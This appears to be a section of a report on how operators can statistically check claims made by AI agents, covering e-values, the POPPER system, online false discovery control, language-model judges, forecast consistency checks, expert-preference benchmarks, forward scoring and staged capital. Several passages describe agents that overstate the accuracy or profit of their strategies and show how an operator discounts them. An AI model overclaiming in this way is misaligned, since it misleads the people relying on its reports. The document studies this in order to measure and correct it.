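E-values allow any number of checks. An e-value is the wealth of an imaginary gambler who starts with $1 and bets against the null hypothesis, at odds that would be fair if the null were true. The gambler's expected wealth never rises above $1 if the null is true, however cleverly they bet, but a gambler who bets well can expect to get richer if it is false.

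A gambler who starts with $1 and reaches $20 can reject the null at the 5% level, whenever that happens. Suppose the gambler stops on reaching $20. If the null is true, the odds are fair, so the gambler's average wealth can't exceed the starting $1. But if the gambler reached $20 more than 5% of the time, those cases alone would bring the average above 0.05 × $20, or $1. The rejection remains valid even if the gambler would have lost the money later.

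For example, an agent might claim it can predict whether a company's sales will rise or fall. The null hypothesis is that it is right half the time. A gambler stakes 60% of their wealth on each prediction being right, so their wealth is multiplied by 1.6 when the agent is right and by 0.4 when it is wrong. The bet is fair under the null hypothesis because 1.6 and 0.4 average 1.

| Prediction | Result | Wealth |
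|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | $1.60 |
| 2 | Right | $2.56 |
| 3 | Wrong | $1.02 |
| 4 | Right | $1.64 |
| 5 | Right | $2.62 |
| 6 | Right | $4.19 |
| 7 | Right | $6.71 |
| 8 | Right | $10.74 |
| 9 | Right | $17.18 |
| 10 | Right | $27.49 |

The operator can reject the null after the tenth prediction. A test planned for exactly eight predictions would have rejected it after the eighth, since a coin gives at least seven heads in eight tosses only 3.5% of the time. The operator's test takes longer because it allows stopping at any point. If an agent is right 55% of the time, the expected t-statistic reaches 2 after 400 predictions, but even a gambler who stakes the ideal 10% of their money each time needs about 600 to reach $20.

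Staking too much doesn't raise the false-positive rate, but it can hide real skill. If the gambler staked 60% of its wealth on each bet, it would eventually lose nearly everything on the agent that is right 55% of the time. An operator who doesn't know how good the agent is can divide the dollar among several gamblers with different stakes, because their combined wealth is still a valid e-value. Reporting only the richest gambler's wealth would again introduce selection bias.

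### Agents that test claims with e-values

Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*, built a system called POPPER that uses e-values to test broad scientific claims. One example is that the gene ZAP70 regulates the production of interleukin-2, a protein in the immune system. No single dataset can settle this, so language-model agents test its implications one by one:

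1. A design agent proposes a test, such as whether ZAP70 and genes related to interleukin-2 are active in the same tissues. It sees the names of the available tables and columns, but not the data.
2. Another model checks whether the result would bear on the original claim, and sends irrelevant tests back.
3. An execution agent writes and runs the code, which produces a p-value.
4. The system converts the p-value to an e-value and multiplies the running total by it.
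5. If the total reaches 1/α, where α is the permitted error rate, the system accepts the claim. Otherwise it designs another test, up to a fixed limit.

The formula e = κ·p^(κ−1), where κ is between 0 and 1, converts a p-value into an e-value, and smaller p-values give larger e-values. With κ at 0.5, the three completed tests of the ZAP70 claim, which had p-values of 1.0, 0.0088 and 0.00047, give e-values of 0.5, 5.3 and 23.1. Their product is 61. The published combined value is 30.78, which would fit if a fourth test that produced no result also counted as 0.5. Both combined values are above 10, the threshold for the 10% error rate used in the experiments.

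Multiplying e-values is valid only if each p-value is valid given everything the agents had already seen. An agent therefore can't run five variations of a test on the same patients and multiply the results. Hiding the data from the design agent is meant to keep it from using them to choose tests that will succeed.

Huang and colleagues compared POPPER with altered versions of it on three sets of claims, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. The table shows the range across the three sets.

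| Version | False claims accepted | True claims accepted |
|---|---|---|
| POPPER | 8–10% | 58–64% |
| No relevance check | 13–34% | 61–90% |
| Fisher's method of combining p-values instead of e-values | 17–31% | 65–80% |

The guarantee also depends on the agents' competence. With the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, POPPER accepted 78% of the false claims in one set. Of the system's failures that the researchers examined, 36% were due to misinterpreted p-values and 17% to tests that didn't follow from the claim.

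The table probably understates the system's error rates on real data, because the researchers created false claims by shuffling columns of data at random. Shuffling removes every relationship, including misleading ones. In real data, two genes may be active in the same tissues without either regulating the other, and a correlation test would then support the false claim that one regulates the other. More tests of the same kind would add to the apparent evidence for that claim.

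### Controlling errors in a stream of claims

POPPER's error rate applies to each claim separately. Suppose an agent submits 1,000 claims, of which 50 are true. If the system accepts 60% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones, it will accept 30 true claims and 95 false ones, so about three-quarters of the claims it accepts will be false. Huang and colleagues leave controlling the false discovery rate to future work.

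The Benjamini–Hochberg–Yekutieli method sorts a complete list of p-values, which an operator doesn't have if the agent keeps producing new claims. Online false discovery control decides on each claim without knowing what will follow. In a rule called e-LOND, the operator first divides a budget of 1 among all future claims, for example 1/2 for the first, 1/6 for the second, and 1/(t(t + 1)) for claim number t. The operator then accepts a claim if its e-value is at least:

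1 / (α × the claim's share × (number of claims accepted so far + 1))

| Claim | Share of the budget | Threshold if no earlier claim passed | Threshold if all earlier claims passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 1/6 | 60 | 30 |
| 3 | 1/12 | 120 | 40 |
| 10 | 1/110 | 1,100 | 110 |

These thresholds keep the false discovery rate at or below α, which is 10% here. A false claim accepted after R others makes up at most 1/(R + 1) of the final list, and the threshold ensures that this fraction is no larger than α times the claim's share times its e-value. A false claim's e-value averages at most 1, so each false claim adds at most α times its share to the false discovery rate. The shares sum to 1, so all the false claims together add at most α.

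The threshold for accepting an agent's claims rises as the agent submits many weak ones and falls as its claims keep passing. When outcomes are slow, the operator may have to decide on a new claim before older ones have resolved. Unresolved claims count as not accepted, so the guarantee still holds, but the threshold stays high for longer.

### Asking other models to judge the reasoning

Before any outcomes arrive, an operator can ask other language models to judge an agent's reasoning. *ValueBlindBench* (Chang, Zhu and Chen, 2026) tested this on investment decisions. Four models made 1,000 decisions about cryptocurrency portfolios, each based on an hour of price data and a set of trading limits, and explained each one. Three models then scored the explanations from 1 to 5 on six qualities, such as how well the agent handled risk.

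The judges largely agreed, with an average weighted kappa of 0.72, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. But their kappa was only 0.20 for awareness of constraints such as borrowing limits, which an investor would particularly want to check.

Chang and colleagues also planted 100 artificial rationales to see what the judges were rewarding:

| Type of rationale | Average score |
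|---|---|
| The models' ordinary rationales | 4.35 |
| Correct but no more than 60 tokens long | 1.54 |
| Long and confident but wrong | 1.44 |

The judges gave confident nonsense low scores, but they scored brief, correct reasoning almost as low. Agreement between judges can't reveal such a bias if they all share it. Chang and colleagues attribute the low scores for brief reasoning to a threshold near 60 tokens. But length alone probably doesn't explain them, because 84% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's ordinary rationales were also below 60 tokens, and its average score was within 0.02 points of GPT-5.5's and Qwen3's. The brief planted rationales must have lacked something else that the judges reward.

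The wording of the scoring guide also affected which model ranked first. Claude Sonnet 4.6 originally scored highest on awareness of constraints. The researchers then required explicit arithmetic on cash, positions and borrowing for top marks, and Qwen3 came first when one judge rescored 120 rationales. Nobody has compared the scores with later returns, so the rationales rated highest might not lead to higher returns, even if the judge is unbiased.

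### Checking whether forecasts fit together

A forecaster who gives an event a 50% chance and its opposite a 60% chance must be wrong somewhere, and we can know this before the outcome arrives. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) turned this idea into ten checks in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*. One check requires the chance of A, multiplied by the chance of B if A happens, to equal the chance that both happen. They measured each inconsistency by the profit someone could guarantee by betting against the forecasts.

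The researchers ran the checks on forecasters built from eight language models from 2024, including GPT-4o and o1-preview. The questions were about events after the models' training cutoffs and had since resolved, so the researchers could also calculate a Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the result (1 or 0). More consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate. The correlation was above 0.9 for some checks, including the one on conditional probabilities, but weak for others.

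Checks that rule out lazy answers are likely to be better guides to skill, which may explain the difference between checks. A forecaster that answers 50% to every question has no skill, yet it passes seven of the ten checks. It fails the conditional check because half of 50% is 25%, not 50%.

Consistency was a poor target, though. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that answers related questions and adjusts its answers to remove contradictions. It became more consistent on the checks it used, but not on other checks, and its forecasts were no more accurate. More capable models are probably both more consistent and more accurate, but removing contradictions from a weak model's forecasts doesn't supply the knowledge it lacks. The questions resolved within a few months, and the researchers only hypothesise that consistency and accuracy are correlated over longer horizons. They published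 3,000 further checks on questions that resolve by 2028.

### Predicting what experts would prefer

An operator might also use expert opinion in place of an outcome. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models prefer the same AI safety research proposals as experienced researchers do. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5, first alone and then after discussing their disagreements in pairs. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher scored at least two points apart with strong confidence.

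Researchers who hadn't taken part in that discussion preferred the same proposal in an estimated 77% of pairs. The best of 19 models, Claude Fable 5, did so in 60%. Much of its lead over chance could be luck, since it was the top scorer of 19. With 92 pairs, random guessing has a standard error of 5.2 points, so the best of 19 independent guessers should score about 59.6%. Fable 5 may still have some real ability, because models often make the same mistakes, which would lower that figure, and because its score rose from 48% to 60% when it spent more effort on reasoning.

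The other 18 models scored within the range expected from guessing. They include Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which are among the best models on general tests of agents.

Baig and colleagues traced some of the models' errors to the questions the proposals were meant to answer. Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If that figure and the overall 60% come from the same setup, it agreed on only about four of the other 18 pairs, in which both proposals answered the same question. Models tended to favour whichever proposal answered the question better, although the scoring guide they could see told researchers not to focus on this. Hiding the question improved accuracy on those pairs by 17 points.

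The human figure of 77% isn't a fair measure of what one expert can do alone, because it applies to clear-cut preferences formed after a discussion that the models didn't have. Before discussion, researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time. The labels also record which proposals researchers liked, not which ones led to useful results, so a model that matched them perfectly would have learned the experts' mistakes too.

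### Forward scoring: recording claims and waiting

Forward scoring means recording an agent's claims before their outcomes are known and scoring them as the outcomes arrive. The operator can use this growing record to judge how far to trust the agent's next claim, but still has to wait for the first outcomes.

Each entry needs a date, a prediction, the date when the outcome is due, and a scoring rule. The prediction must be precise enough to be proved wrong, such as "this strategy will earn at least 3% after costs by 30 June" rather than "this strategy is promising". Experience with human strategies supports keeping dated records, because researchers had to know when predictors were published and smart-beta indexes were listed to measure how much they decayed. Recording a prediction after the model's training cutoff, as in the forward trading tests, also ensures that the model can't have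 memorized the outcome, though most of those tests ended within weeks.

Scoring outcomes as they arrive can introduce bias. Suppose an agent recommends 100 business ideas and predicts that each will be profitable within a year. Half fail within three months, and the other half succeed only at the end of the year. After three months, every resolved claim is a failure, even though half of all the claims will prove correct. The operator should group claims by due date and judge each group once all its outcomes are in. A surrogate index can give an earlier estimate, but the operator should record its predictions as claims, not outcomes.

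The scoring rule also affects what an agent has an incentive to claim. The Brier score, where lower is better, rewards honest probabilities. If an event has a 60% chance, a forecast of 60% has an expected score of 0.24, while a forecast of 90% has an expected score of 0.33. A rule that rewarded only the highest claimed profit would encourage the overclaiming that the record is supposed to measure.

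### Discounting an agent that has overclaimed before

Once some outcomes are in, the operator can subtract the agent's usual overclaim from its new claims. With only a few outcomes, it makes sense to combine the agent's record with that of similar agents, using the shrinkage formula. Suppose agents of this kind overstate their models' accuracy by 2 points on average, with a standard deviation of 1 point between agents. Each agent's overclaim also varies from claim to claim, with a standard deviation of 4 points.

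If an agent has overclaimed by an average of 5 points on eight claims, the error variance of that average is 16/8, or 2. The agent's own record therefore gets a weight of 1/(1 + 2), or one-third, and its estimated overclaim is 2 + (5 − 2)/3, or 3 points. The operator should expect a claimed gain of 6 points to turn out to be about 3. If the average were still 5 points after 32 claims, the weight would rise to two-thirds and the expected gain would fall to 2.

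The evidence for this step is indirect. Several studies found patterns in overclaiming, but these depend on more than who makes the claim. On Everesteer's data, agents that validated on random days usually overclaimed heavily, while those that validated in time order overclaimed very little. On Quantopian, the gap between backtest and later performance grew with the number of backtests. An operator should therefore keep separate records for different validation methods and search sizes, even though this leaves fewer outcomes in each record.

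An agent's past record may also stop applying when its underlying model changes. In the immigration experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6's estimates followed its assigned beliefs, while Sonnet 5.5's didn't. That change was an improvement, but the operator can't assume every update will be. After an update, the old record is best treated as evidence about a similar agent and given less weight than the new model's own results.

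### Raising the stakes in stages

An operator can also give an agent more money or freedom as evidence builds. E-values suit this because they stay valid no matter when the operator checks them. The table shows the largest chance that a worthless strategy ever reaches each level of wealth, and roughly how long a good strategy takes to reach it if the gambler bets ideally. For a strategy with a Sharpe ratio of SR, log wealth grows by about SR²/2 a year.

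| Wealth needed for the next stage | Chance that a worthless strategy ever gets there | Time at a Sharpe ratio of 1 | Time at a Sharpe ratio of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | At most 20% | 3.2 years | 0.8 years |
| $20 | At most 5% | 6.0 years | 1.5 years |
| $100 | At most 1% | 9.2 years | 2.3 years |

Suppose the operator starts with $10,000 and caps the strategy's capital at $10,000 times the gambler's current wealth. The operator then has to reduce the capital when the gambler's wealth falls. If the strategy is worthless, its expected capital never exceeds $10,000, because the gambler's expected wealth never exceeds $1.

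The null hypothesis has to match what the operator cares about. Suppose a strategy gains 1% in most months but has a one-in-60 chance each month of losing 60%. It loses money slightly on average, yet it has a 67% chance of no losing months in its first two years. A gambler who bet at even odds that each month would be profitable would turn $1 into about $79,000 after 24 good months.

A gambler testing whether the average return is above zero must be able to survive a 60% loss. The largest allowed bet multiplies wealth by only about 1.017 in each good month, so $1 grows to about $1.49 after two years of good months, far below the first stage. The calculation depends on the operator naming the worst possible loss in advance. If the real worst case is a 90% loss, the protection is weaker than it seems.

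The mathematical case for staged stakes assumes that the strategy works equally well at every size. Gencay's backtests assume that a trade's effect on the price grows with the square root of its size. Under that assumption, a fund that multiplies its trades by 100 loses ten times as much to price impact on each dollar it trades. If price impact cost 0.1% a year in the first stage, it would cost 1% in the last, which could turn a small real profit into a loss. The fund therefore has to collect part of the evidence again at each new size.
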